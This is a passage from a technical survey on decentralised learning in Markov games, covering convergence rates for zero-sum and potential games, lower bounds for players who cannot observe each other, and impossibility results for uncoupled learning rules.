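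Yongacoglu and colleagues ran 500 trials of a game with two players, two states, two actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8. At equilibrium, the players choose the same action in the low-cost state and different actions in the high-cost state, because differing makes a return to the low-cost state more likely. Each phase had a random length between 5,000 and 15,000 stages, and the parameters were $\rho=0.05$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\delta=0.5$.

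| Stage | Trials at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 62% |
| 20,000 | 73% |
| 30,000 | 97% |
| 40,000 | 98% |

The players therefore needed only a few revisions each. The proof is far more pessimistic. It bounds the chance of reaching an equilibrium within $L$ bursts from below by about

$$\prod_j \min\Big\{\frac{1-\lambda_j}{|\Pi_j|},\,\lambda_j\Big\}^{(R+1)L},$$

where $|\Pi_j|$ is player $j$'s number of deterministic policies and $L$ is now one more than the greatest number of switches required. Here each player has four policies, $R=3$ and $L=2$, so the bound is $0.2^{16}$, or about seven in a trillion. To guarantee an equilibrium 98% of the time, the proof would need the chance of leaving one over two bursts to be around $10^{-13}$. The bound is so small because it counts only one particular sequence of switches and non-switches, when many others would also succeed.

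The simulation shows that unsynchronised learning can work, but every trial used a constant rate, so it doesn't show how much the constant rate contributes. Shrinking rates might also have done well, because the phases were long and the game was small.

### Searching for the best joint policy

In a common-interest game, players who follow best replies may stop at an inferior equilibrium. In the two-state game, for example, they may settle on action 2 in both states. Neither then has a reason to switch alone, although both would do better if they always chose action 1. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, give players a reason to switch by letting them remember how well they have done before.

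The phases are synchronised again and learning within them is unchanged. At the end of a phase each player does the following.

1. Add up the estimated values of its baseline actions over all states. This sum is the phase's score.
2. Set an aspiration level slightly below its best score in the previous $W$ phases.
3. If the score reaches that level, revise as before by best replies with inertia, but with a small probability $\nu$ choose a deterministic policy at random.
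4. If the score falls short, choose a policy at random with a much larger probability $\kappa$. Otherwise use any other revision rule, such as best replies with inertia.

The best joint policies have strictly higher true scores than all others, so a player with accurate estimates can recognise one by comparing its score with those in memory. The memory has to be finite, because a single overestimate could otherwise set a standard that no policy can meet. Satisfied players also need to experiment occasionally, since they may not have encountered any of the best joint policies in the last $W$ phases.

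An idealised process, in which the players always know whether their joint policy is the best, shows why this works. They leave it with probability at most $\sum_i\nu_i$ per phase, since somebody has to experiment. From anywhere else, they all choose their part of it at random with probability at least $\prod_i\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|$. The long-run share of phases at a best joint policy is therefore at least

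$$\frac{\prod_i\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|}{\sum_i\nu_i+\prod_i\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|}.$$

This approaches 1 as the $\nu_i$ shrink with the $\kappa_i$ fixed. The theorem for the real algorithm states that the probability of a best joint policy is eventually at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the $\nu_i$ are small enough and the memory and phases are long enough. It extends to games where the players' rewards differ, provided all players strictly prefer the same joint policies. If the players also keep $\kappa$ small and use best replies with inertia when not searching at random, they reach an equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game.

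Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a two-player game with two states, in which both players pay the same costs. In the high-cost state, they have a good chance of leaving only if they choose an action that costs 13 instead of 10. The game has one best joint policy and three kinds of inferior equilibrium. In one version of the algorithm, dissatisfied players mostly used best replies and searched at random with probability $\nu+0.1$. In another, they always searched at random, so $\kappa=1$ and the lower bound is easy to calculate.

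| $\nu$ | Best replies and some search | Random search only | Lower bound for random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 43% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 78% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 95% | 97% |

Each percentage is the share of phases spent at the best joint policy. For random search, the percentages follow the bound closely, though the last is slightly below it. This is possible because the bound assumes that players recognise the best policy without error.

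Random search works here because there are only 16 deterministic joint policies. With 20 states and 10 actions, each player has $10^{20}$ deterministic policies, and two players who search at random for a single best pair would need $10^{40}$ phases on average. Best replies can shorten the search in practice, but the theorem does not rely on them. The proof also requires a much longer memory than the simulations used. With $\nu=0.001$ and four policies per player, $W$ would have to exceed 280 million phases, compared with 30 and 50 in the two versions above.

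Players with some prior knowledge can do without the memory by fixing the aspiration level in advance. The baseline policies converge to a best joint policy with probability 1 if the level separates the best joint policies from all the others, the phases lengthen fast enough, and satisfied players experiment less and less. In the test game, the total cost over the two starting states is 26.8 for the best joint policy and at least 55 for any other, so the level of 30 that Yongacoglu and colleagues chose separates them. With this level and $\nu=0.001$, the players spent 98% of phases at the best joint policy when they used best replies and 91% when they used random search. But a player that has never seen its reward function usually cannot know where to set the level.

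## Convergence rates and the cost of not seeing the opponent

The convergence theorems for two-speed and three-speed learning describe only the limit, not how long the players need to come close to equilibrium. The earlier calculations with step sizes and temperatures show that this could take longer than any feasible run. A finite-time theorem bounds the gap to equilibrium after $t$ stages. If the gap shrinks like $t^{-r}$, the players need about $\varepsilon^{-1/r}$ stages to reduce it to $\varepsilon$, so a small difference in $r$ can greatly change the number of stages. The following figures ignore constants.

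| Rate | Stages for a gap of 0.01 | Time at 1,000 stages per second | Extra stages to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ | 10 seconds | 4 times as many |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | $10^6$ | 17 minutes | 8 times as many |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ | 28 hours | 16 times as many |
| $t^{-1/8}$ | $10^{16}$ | 317,000 years | 256 times as many |

Results with the same exponent can differ in strength. The strongest results bound the gap of the current policies at every stage simultaneously, with high probability. Others bound only the expected gap, or only the gap of the policies at the end of a run whose length the players fixed in advance. A bound on the average gap over the whole run is weaker still, because it allows very bad policies in a small share of the stages.

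### The first rates for zero-sum Markov games

Most of these results for zero-sum Markov games assume a hitting-time bound $L$, meaning that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most $L$ whatever stationary policies the players use. This is close to the stronger reachability condition in Sayin and colleagues' theorem, but with an explicit bound on the time. In the two-state game, the players leave A with probability at least 1/4 and B with probability 1/2 at each stage, so $L=4$.

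Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, credit the first such rate to a 2021 method by Wei, Lee, Zhang and Luo. Its players hold their policies fixed for a number of stages while they estimate which changes would improve their rewards, then update their policies in all states at once. The number of stages depends on $L$, so both players need a bound on $L$ and have to start and end these phases together. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, converts the result into a rate of $t^{-1/8}$ for the final policies.

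Cai and colleagues' own method needs neither the phases nor the bound on $L$. At each visit to a state, a player updates its policy there and moves its estimate of the state's value a small step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The policy update includes an entropy bonus, which pulls the policy towards uniform random choice and gives each stage game a single equilibrium. After $n$ visits to the state, the bonus and the two step sizes are proportional to

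$$n^{-1/(9+\nu)} \text{ (bonus)}, \qquad n^{-5/(9+\nu)} \text{ (policy)}, \qquad n^{-9/(9+\nu)} \text{ (state value)},$$

where $\nu$ is any positive number. State values therefore change slowly compared with policies, as they do in Sayin and colleagues' method. The difference is that this theorem covers the policies actually played. With high probability, their gap is at most of order $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ at every stage.

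A small $\nu$ gives a slightly better exponent but a much worse constant, because the bound also contains the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$. In the two-state game, reducing $\nu$ from 1 to 0.1 improves the rate only from $t^{-1/10}$ to $t^{-1/9.1}$, but increases this factor from 64 to about 17 million.

Cai and colleagues also study games with no reachability condition, in which the players may hardly ever see some states. For these games they bound a weaker quantity at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$, namely the average gap in the stage games that the players visit, calculated as if both players followed an equilibrium from the next stage on. The bound implies that the players come to behave well in the states they keep visiting, but they may remain unprepared for the others.

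### Doubly smoothed best response

In 2023, Chen and colleagues obtained a rate for a method they call doubly smoothed best response, which is much closer to the best-response rules of the earlier sections. In a repeated game, each policy moves slowly towards the softmax of the player's action values, as in Leslie and Collins's method with separate policies, except that the policy step $\beta$ is a fixed small multiple of the value step $\alpha$. The small policy step and the softmax are the two kinds of smoothing. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ does not have to tend to zero because a policy moves by $\beta$ times its distance from the smoothed best response, and this distance shrinks as the players approach a Nash distribution. The action values can then catch up with the policies at a fixed ratio.

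For Markov games, Chen and colleagues put this rule inside a second loop. The players keep their state values fixed for $K$ stages while they learn in every stage game. They then replace each state's value with $\pi\cdot\hat q$, the estimated value of their current policy in that state, and repeat the process $T$ times. Play continues from whatever state the game has reached, so the players don't have to reset the environment. But both players need the same $K$ and $T$, since they have to replace their state values at the same time.

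The proof follows four errors at once: the errors in the state values and in the action values, the entropy-regularised Nash gap of the stage games, and the amount by which the players' state values fail to cancel. Each would shrink on its own, but the others feed into it. For instance, let $E_j$ be the largest absolute sum of the two players' values for any state after $j$ rounds of the outer loop, and let $e_j$ be the combined error in their action values at the end of the next $K$ stages. Then

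$$E_{j+1} \le \gamma E_j + 2e_j.$$

The perceived stage games therefore become zero-sum at a geometric rate, apart from the error in the action values. Sayin and colleagues had proved only that this happens eventually.

### Why $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples become $1/\varepsilon^8$

Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that the players need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Their 2024 paper gives about $1/\varepsilon^8$ for almost the same algorithm, a rate of $t^{-1/8}$. The two results are compatible because $\varepsilon$ is the distance to a different target in each.

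The first figure holds only "up to a smoothing bias". With a fixed temperature $\tau$, the policies approach a Nash distribution, and the $1/\varepsilon^2$ figure covers only the samples needed to remove the other errors. In a repeated game with $m$ actions per player, the bound still allows a Nash gap of $2\tau\ln m$. In a Markov game, the remaining term is proportional to $\tau\ln m/(1-\gamma)^2$.

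The players could reduce this bias by lowering the temperature $\tau$, but softmax would then make some actions extremely rare. Let $\ell$ be the smallest probability that softmax can give an action. In a repeated game, the proof requires $\beta/\alpha$ to be at most $\tau\ell^3/32$. With two actions and a temperature of 0.1, the bias can be as large as 0.14, $\ell$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the policy step can be at most $3\times10^{-29}$ times the value step. The constant multiplying $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the bound therefore grows exponentially as the temperature falls. For a true Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, the sample bound is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

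In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues add explicit exploration. The target policy is now uniform random choice with probability $\tau$ and the softmax policy otherwise, so every action keeps a probability of roughly $\tau/m$ or more. For a repeated game with constant step sizes, the expected Nash gap after $K$ stages is at most of the order of

$$K(1-\beta)^K + \frac{\alpha}{\tau} + \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\tau^{3/2}} + \frac{\beta}{\alpha\tau^2} + \tau,$$

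if we ignore the number of actions. We can find the cost of a gap of $\varepsilon$ by making every term about that size.

- The last term requires $\tau\approx\varepsilon$.
- The third then requires $\alpha\approx\varepsilon^5$, which also makes the second small enough.
- The fourth requires $\beta\approx\varepsilon^8$.
- The first becomes small only after somewhat more than $1/\beta$ stages, or about $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

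For a gap of 0.01, the value step size is about $10^{-10}$, the policy step size is about $10^{-16}$, and the run lasts about $10^{16}$ stages. The bound for Markov games has the same powers, and the outer loop adds only a logarithmic factor. This bound assumes that the state process is irreducible and aperiodic under every pair of deterministic policies.

Besides using common loop lengths, the players have to choose the target accuracy before they start, because it determines the temperature and both step sizes. The guarantee covers only the expected gap of the final policies. Still, adding exploration requires a very small change to the algorithm and reduces the convergence time from exponential to polynomial.

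### A limit for players who cannot see each other

If the players only want to end up with good policies, and may play badly along the way, they can do much better. In a repeated zero-sum game, they can run EXP3-IX, a standard algorithm for learning from one's own rewards, and average their past policies. The gap of these averages shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Harder Path* that the policies actually played cannot converge this fast when the players do not see each other's actions.

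Their proof uses a family of games with two actions per player. Row loses either 1 or 0 to Column at each stage, and the table gives the probability of losing 1.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | $2/3-c$ | $1/3+c$ |
| Row plays 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Row does not know the small number $c$, which may be positive or negative. Column's equilibrium policy is (1/2, 1/2) in all of these games. Row's equilibrium probability of action 1 is $1/(2-6c)$, which is about 0.515 for $c=0.01$ and 0.485 for $c=-0.01$. No single policy is good in both cases, so Row has to find out which game it is playing.

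Suppose Column plays action 1 with probability $1/2+d$. Row's expected losses are

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{d}{3}-2cd \;\text{ for action 1}, \qquad \tfrac12-\tfrac{d}{3} \;\text{ for action 2}.$$

The unknown $c$ appears only in the product $cd$. If Column plays its equilibrium policy exactly, then $d=0$, both of Row's actions lose half the time, and Row learns nothing about $c$ however long it plays.

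In the two games with $c=\pm0.01$, Row's expected loss from action 1 differs by 0.02 if Column always plays action 1. Row needs about 625 trials of that action for the standard error of its average loss to fall to 0.02. If Column is only 0.01 away from equilibrium, the difference is 0.0004, and Row needs about 1.6 million trials for the standard error to fall to that size.

The exponent follows from adding up this information. One trial contributes an amount proportional to $(cd)^2$. If the gap at stage $k$ is at most about $k^{-r}$, then Column's error $d$ is also at most about $k^{-r}$. To meet the same standard at stage $t$, Row must be able to detect a $c$ of about $t^{-r}$. Its total information is then at most of the order of

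$$t^{-2r}\sum_{k\le t}k^{-2r} \approx t^{1-4r}.$$

If $r$ is greater than 1/4, this tends to zero and Row cannot tell the games apart. The gap therefore cannot shrink faster than $t^{-1/4}$.

This limit applies to guarantees in mean square or with high probability. If only the expected gap matters, Column can make a large mistake with probability $k^{-r}$ and play its equilibrium policy otherwise. The expected gap is still about $k^{-r}$, but Row gains information in proportion to $k^{-r}$ instead of $k^{-2r}$. The same sum becomes $t^{1-3r}$, so the limit becomes $t^{-1/3}$.

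The lower bound holds even if Column already knows its equilibrium policy and the players share random numbers, provided that nobody observes Column's actions. It also applies to algorithms for Markov games, since a repeated game is a Markov game with one state. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete absence of communication is hard to define, because a player could in principle send a message by choosing policies that affect the other's rewards.

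### Reaching $t^{-1/4}$ in repeated games

Fiegel and colleagues (2025) also present two methods that reach the limit in mean square, though each requires some coordination. In the first, the players use a shared random number to decide whether both explore or both play their best policies so far. They explore with probability $t^{-1/2}$, so exploration becomes rare but never stops.

The second method uses entropy regularisation and requires the players to fix the total number of stages $T$, the horizon, in advance. At an earlier stage $t$, the guarantee is only about $T^{1/4}/\sqrt t$. For $T=10^8$, this is 1 after 10,000 stages, 0.1 after a million and 0.01 at the end. The players can avoid fixing a horizon by repeatedly starting a new run of twice the length and gradually switching over to it, but they then need a shared random number to switch together.

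In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) need neither the shared random number nor the horizon. Their bound of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, holds at every stage with high probability. The players must set the confidence level beforehand, because the amount of regularisation depends on it.

The main change is to replace entropy with the log barrier, $-\sum_a\ln\pi(a)$, which rises steeply as any action's probability approaches zero. The players divide each loss by the probability of the action taken, much as individual Q-learning divides its steps. For an action with probability 0.001, a loss of 1 becomes an estimate of 1,000. With a step size of 0.01, the usual entropy-based update multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-10}$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, whereas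 the log-barrier update divides it by only 1.01. A single unlucky trial therefore cannot eliminate an action, which is why the result holds with high probability and not just on average.

The step size shrinks like $t^{-3/4}$ and the regularisation like $t^{-1/4}$. Their product, $1/t$, is the fraction by which the regularisation reduces the squared error at each stage. Noise adds the square of the step size, $t^{-3/2}$, to the squared error. The reduction and the noise balance when the squared error is about $t^{-1/2}$, so the error is about $t^{-1/4}$, the same size as the bias from regularisation.

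### ARTD in zero-sum Markov games

In October 2026, Zhang achieved the same rate in zero-sum Markov games under the hitting-time assumption, using Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD). "TD" stands for temporal difference, the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward plus discounted next value that the player observes. The bound of about $t^{-1/4}$ holds with high probability for the policies played at every stage. Its exponent cannot be improved, because of the lower bound for repeated games.

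In the earlier method by Cai and colleagues, one state-value estimate had to follow new observations quickly enough to be accurate, but it also defined the stage games, which should change slowly while the players learn in them. ARTD instead keeps two numbers for each state, a moving average $z(s)$ that follows the observations and a slower estimate $w(s)$ that defines the stage games. Both are in units in which rewards and values lie between 0 and 1.

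Play proceeds in covers, each lasting until the game has made at least one transition from every state. Within a cover, $w$ and the temperature $\tau$ stay fixed, so the players play every stage game at least once before it changes. After each stage in state $s$ that yields reward $r$ and next state $s'$, a player takes three steps.

1. Calculate the target $Y=(1-\gamma)r+\gamma w(s')$.
2. Move $z(s)$ a small fraction of the way towards $Y$.
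3. Update the policy at $s$ from $Y-w(s)$, divided by the probability of the action taken, with log-barrier regularisation of strength $\tau$.

At the end of the cover the player revises the state values by

$$w(s) \leftarrow w(s)+\beta\,\mathrm{clip}\big(z(s)-w(s)\big),$$

where the clip cuts off any difference larger than $\tau$ in either direction. No state value can then move by more than $\beta\tau$ in one cover, even if it is badly wrong, and the policies can keep up with the changing stage games.

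The player then lowers the temperature at a rate that depends on the largest difference between $z$ and $w$. While this difference is below $\tau$, the temperature falls at its full rate. Above $\tau$, the full rate is multiplied by $\tau$ divided by the difference. For example, if $\tau=0.01$ and the largest difference is 0.2, the temperature falls at one twentieth of the full rate. This adaptive regularisation stops the players from seeking more precision in their policies than the accuracy of their state values allows.

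The step sizes also depend on the temperature. Let $\theta$ be the temperature relative to the range of possible targets. If we ignore constants and the number of actions, the step sizes at low temperatures are $\theta^2$, $\theta^3$ and $\theta^4$.

| Relative temperature $\theta$ | Moving averages | Policies | State values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ |

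Each update is slower than the one before by a factor of $\theta$, which tends to zero. ARTD therefore has three timescales, in the same order as those of actor-dual-critic dynamics, but it has no table of action values.

The slowest update determines the rate. When a state value is far from its target, it moves by $\beta\tau$ per cover, while the target can move away by at most $\gamma\beta\tau$. The value therefore gains at least $(1-\gamma)\beta\tau$ on its target, and the temperature can safely fall by a fraction proportional to $\beta$ per cover. Since $\beta$ is proportional to $\tau^4$, the players need about $\tau^{-4}$ covers to reach temperature $\tau$. A cover lasts about $L+1$ stages, and the gap is proportional to $\tau$, so the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$.

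With $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions for the two players, the full bound is of the order of

$$\frac{(m_1+m_2)\,(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,t^{1/4}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. In the two-state game, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $t^{-1/4}$ is about 28. This raises the number of stages for a gap of 0.01 from $10^8$ to about $6.6\times10^{13}$, before any constants or logarithms. The exponent is a great improvement, but the bound does not promise fast learning even in a tiny game.

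The players don't need to know $L$, the horizon or a confidence level, and because both see the state, their covers end together without an agreed clock. But each player must know how many actions the other has and whether it is itself the first or second player. Their rewards are exactly opposed, so each can work out the same $r$ from its own reward. Both also start from the same estimates, so their values of $z$, $w$ and $\tau$ are always identical. This removes the problem of stage games that are not quite zero-sum, which took up much of Sayin and colleagues' proof. Although the players use only their own actions and rewards during play, ARTD is not an algorithm for players who are unaware of each other, because it relies on this shared knowledge and these shared starting estimates.

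| Method | What the bound covers | Rate | What the players need in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | final policies, with high probability | $t^{-1/8}$ | a hitting-time bound, the run length and common phases |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | every stage, with high probability | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | the same step-size formulas |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | final policies, in expectation | $t^{-1/8}$ | the loop lengths and target accuracy |
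| ARTD, 2026 | every stage, with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | both action counts, their roles and common starting estimates |

### What seeing the opponent's actions is worth

If Row can see Column's actions in the games from the lower bound, it can estimate each entry of the payoff table separately, so Column's mix no longer hides the value of $c$. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* that players who see each other's actions in a repeated zero-sum game can achieve a convergence rate of $t^{-1/2}$ at every stage with high probability. Their players estimate the payoff table, solve the estimated game with a log barrier, and play the solution while they collect data for the next estimate. They revise their policies only about $\ln t$ times in $t$ stages.

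The players still need to explore carefully. To measure how good a pair of actions is, they must know what each player could gain by deviating, and finding this out may require trying much worse pairs. Hait and colleagues give an example with three actions per player, in which one pair has a gap of $2\varepsilon$ but the only entries that reveal $\varepsilon$ belong to pairs with a gap of more than 1. Players who ruled out those pairs early would never learn $\varepsilon$, so the log barrier keeps a small probability on every action.

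With $d$ actions per player, this method's bound is about $d^2/\sqrt t$. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, September 2026) improved it to about $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Zhang also worked out how Fiegel and colleagues' 2026 bound for unseen actions depends on $d$. The table compares the resulting bounds for a gap of 0.01, again without constants and logarithms.

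| Opponent's actions | Stages in general | With 2 actions each | With 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, Zhang | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^4$ | $10^5$ |
| Seen, Hait and colleagues | $d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^5$ | $10^8$ |
| Unseen, Fiegel and colleagues | $d^8/\varepsilon^4$ | $2.6\times10^{10}$ | $10^{16}$ |

Only part of the difference is unavoidable when a player cannot see the opponent. The lower bound shows that the change from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$ is necessary, but it uses games with two actions and does not justify the factor $d^8$. A better analysis or algorithm might remove much of that factor.

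### Independent policy gradient in potential games

Potential games have a separate line of finite-time results, mostly for independent policy gradient, in which each player repeatedly changes its own policy in the direction that raises its own value fastest. In a zero-sum game, this can make the players circle around an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) addressed this by giving the two players very different learning rates. However, the players must then agree on who learns slowly, and the convergence result covers only one player's policy.

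In a Markov potential game, equal speeds are enough, because the direction that improves a player's own value also raises the potential $\Phi$.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews how the rates developed from there. After the first proofs of global convergence, Ding and colleagues showed that players with exact gradients need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. Sun and colleagues later reduced this to about $1/\varepsilon$, also with exact values. One such iteration can correspond to a very large number of plays, so these counts are not comparable with the numbers of stages above.

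Dong and colleagues worked with sampled costs instead. They bounded the Nash regret, which sums the gaps of the policies used over time, by $T^{4/5}$, so the average gap is at most about $T^{-1/5}$. Their players estimate gradients in episodes, so they must all keep their policies fixed during the same periods.

Etesami extends the theory to nearly potential games, in which a single function gives each player's gain or loss from changing policy to within $\alpha$. In the first version of the method, the players again collect samples in episodes during which their policies stay fixed, and their average gap is about $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability. In the second version, each player instead uses one observed cost after every stage to update its policy in the current state only, and the rate is $T^{-2/15}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an average gap of 0.01 takes $10^8$ stages with fixed-policy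 episodes and $10^{15}$ without them.

Both bounds also contain terms that do not shrink with time. These terms depend on $\alpha$, on any lasting bias in the players' estimates, and on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. In the two-state game, one player can change the probability of reaching B from A by 1/2, which is a large effect. The bounds are more informative when each player has little influence on the state, as in Etesami's example of many users who send jobs to shared machines and see only their own delays.

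The bounds improve on the earlier theory of potential games in one respect, because they do not contain the factor $D$ from Maheshwari and colleagues' proof. This factor compares how often different policies visit each state and can be enormous in games with many states. But the bounds apply to a different learning rule, in which the players update their policies directly from sampled costs, and they limit only the average gap.

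## Guarantees and impossibility results for general-sum games

The convergence theorems so far cover zero-sum games, potential games and a few close relatives. Most real interactions fall outside these classes because the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. If such a game is close enough to a potential game, part of the guarantee for potential games still holds. For general-sum games, a series of theorems rules out most of the guarantees one might want, and the methods that avoid these results either search at random or reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

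### Games that are close to potential games

Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Decentralized Learning in General-sum Markov Games*, relax the definition of a potential function. A bounded function $\Phi$ is a Markov near-potential function with closeness parameter $\kappa$ if, whenever one player $i$ switches from $\pi^i$ to $\tilde\pi^i$ and the others stay put,

$$\Big|\big(\Phi(s,\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\Phi(s,\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\big)-\big(v^i_{\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s)-v^i_\pi(s)\big)\Big| \le \kappa\,\|\tilde\pi^i-\pi^i\|_2$$

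from every state $s$. The distance on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the player's action probabilities. An exact potential function has $\kappa=0$.

An older relaxation, the Markov $\alpha$-potential function of Guo and colleagues, defines the nearly potential games in Etesami's regret bounds. It replaces the right-hand side with a constant $\alpha$, however large the policy change is. If a player changes its policy by a distance of 0.001, a near-potential function matches the change in the player's value to within $0.001\kappa$, while an $\alpha$-potential function may be wrong by $\alpha$ and even rise when the player's value falls. This matters for slow policy updates because every change is small. A near-potential function with closeness $\kappa$ is also an $\alpha$-potential function with $\alpha\le\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states,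 so policies that maximise it from every state are a $\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}$-Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose a game has one state and $\gamma=0$. Both players receive the shared rewards of state B, but Column also transfers $\delta$ to Row when their actions match, and Row transfers $\delta$ to Column when they differ. The shared reward is then a near-potential function with $\kappa=\sqrt2\,\delta$ and an $\alpha$-potential function with $\alpha=2\delta$.

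Maheshwari and colleagues apply their algorithm for potential games, with its fast action values and slow policies, without changing it. In a potential game, $\Phi$ rises at a rate of at least $\eta\varepsilon/D$ whenever some player could gain more than $\varepsilon$. Here $D$ again compares how often different policies visit each state, and $\eta$ is the lowest relative speed of any state's updates. With a near-potential function, the rise can fall short by $\kappa$ times the speed of each player's policy, which is at most $\sqrt{2|S|}$. With $N$ players, $\Phi$ is therefore still certain to rise if

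$$\varepsilon > \Theta\kappa, \qquad \Theta = \frac{DN\sqrt{2|S|}}{\eta}.$$

The first theorem allows for exploration by adding a small number $\lambda>0$ to $\kappa$, and it requires the players to keep their exploration probability below a limit proportional to $\lambda$. The policies then converge with probability 1 to the set where $\Phi$ is at least its lowest value among the $\Theta(\kappa+\lambda)$-Nash equilibria. As in the exact case, the policies themselves need not be near an equilibrium.

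The second theorem also assumes that the game has finitely many equilibria and that $\Phi$ is Lipschitz in the policies. If $\kappa+\lambda$ is small enough, the policies then end up in a neighbourhood of a single equilibrium, and this neighbourhood shrinks to a point as $\kappa+\lambda$ tends to zero. The threshold for $\kappa+\lambda$ depends on the game, including how far apart its equilibria are.

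The factor $\Theta$ limits how much conflict the theory covers. In the one-state example, $\Theta$ is $2\sqrt2$, so the first theorem concerns $4\delta$-equilibria, which is a reasonable guarantee when $\delta$ is 0.05. But with two players, 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, $\Theta$ is at least 283. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a closeness of 0.1 then gives a tolerance of at least 28, but no player can gain more than 20.

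Maheshwari and colleagues also prove that every finite Markov game has a near-potential function. Their proof sets $\Phi=0$. The left-hand side of the definition is then the change in the player's own value, which they bound by $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the distance between the policies, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This constant is slightly too small. With one state, $\gamma=0$ and two actions with rewards 1 and −1, switching from always playing one action to always playing the other changes the value by 2, and the distance between these policies is $\sqrt2$. So $\kappa$ must be at least $\sqrt2$, but their formula gives 1. Multiplying the constant by the square root of the player's number of actions fixes the proof.

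The repaired result still gives no information about learning. If $\Phi$ is zero everywhere, every policy has the same potential as any equilibrium, so the set in the first theorem contains all policies. A useful guarantee requires a better $\Phi$ with a small $\kappa$. Someone who knows the whole game can search for the best $\Phi$ by solving a linear programme with infinitely many constraints, but the players cannot tell from their own rewards whether a good one exists.

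The same limitation applies to $\alpha$-potential functions. Etesami shows that when the potential is the discounted value of some function of states and actions, the error $\alpha$ appears only once in the bound on the average gap and isn't multiplied by other constants. But choosing $\Phi=0$ makes $\alpha$ as large as the largest gain any player could make. Guo and colleagues identify congestion games and slightly perturbed team games as cases where $\alpha$ can be small.

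### A rule that ignores others' payoffs cannot be stable everywhere

The impossibility theorems mostly concern repeated games, but they apply to Markov games too, because these include repeated games. The best known is the 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which concerns learning rules of the form

$$\frac{dx^i}{dt} = F^i(x;u^i),$$

where $x$ contains every player's current policy and $u^i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. Such a rule is uncoupled and deterministic, and it has no memory beyond the current policies. The theorem adds two technical conditions. $F$ must be continuously differentiable, and at the equilibrium all eigenvalues of its matrix of partial derivatives must have negative real parts, so that small disturbances die out exponentially.

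Under these conditions, no rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games that have a unique equilibrium and are very close to one particular game. Hart and Mas-Colell's second proof uses Jordan's three-player game.

The players stand in a circle, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. Player $i$ receives $a_i$ for choosing action 1 when the next player chooses 2, and 1 for choosing action 2 when the next player chooses 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. Let $x^i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses action 1. In the unique equilibrium every player is indifferent, so

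$$a_i\,(1-x^{i+1}) = x^{i+1}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x^{i+1}=\frac{a_i}{1+a_i}.$$

A player's equilibrium policy therefore depends on the payoffs of the player before it and not on its own.

1. Start with $a_1=a_2=a_3=1$, so that the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).
2. Pick any $y$ close to 1/2 and change only player 3's payoff, to $a_3=y/(1-y)$. The equilibrium becomes $(y,1/2,1/2)$, and player 1 must be at rest there.
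3. Player 1's payoffs have not changed and its rule depends on nothing else except the current policies. It must therefore also be at rest at $(y,1/2,1/2)$ in the original game.
4. This holds for every $y$ near 1/2, so the derivative of $F^1$ with respect to $x^1$ is zero at the original equilibrium. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3.
5. The diagonal of the matrix of derivatives is therefore zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

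In other words, nothing pulls player 1 back to 1/2, because its own payoffs contain no information about whether 1/2 is correct.

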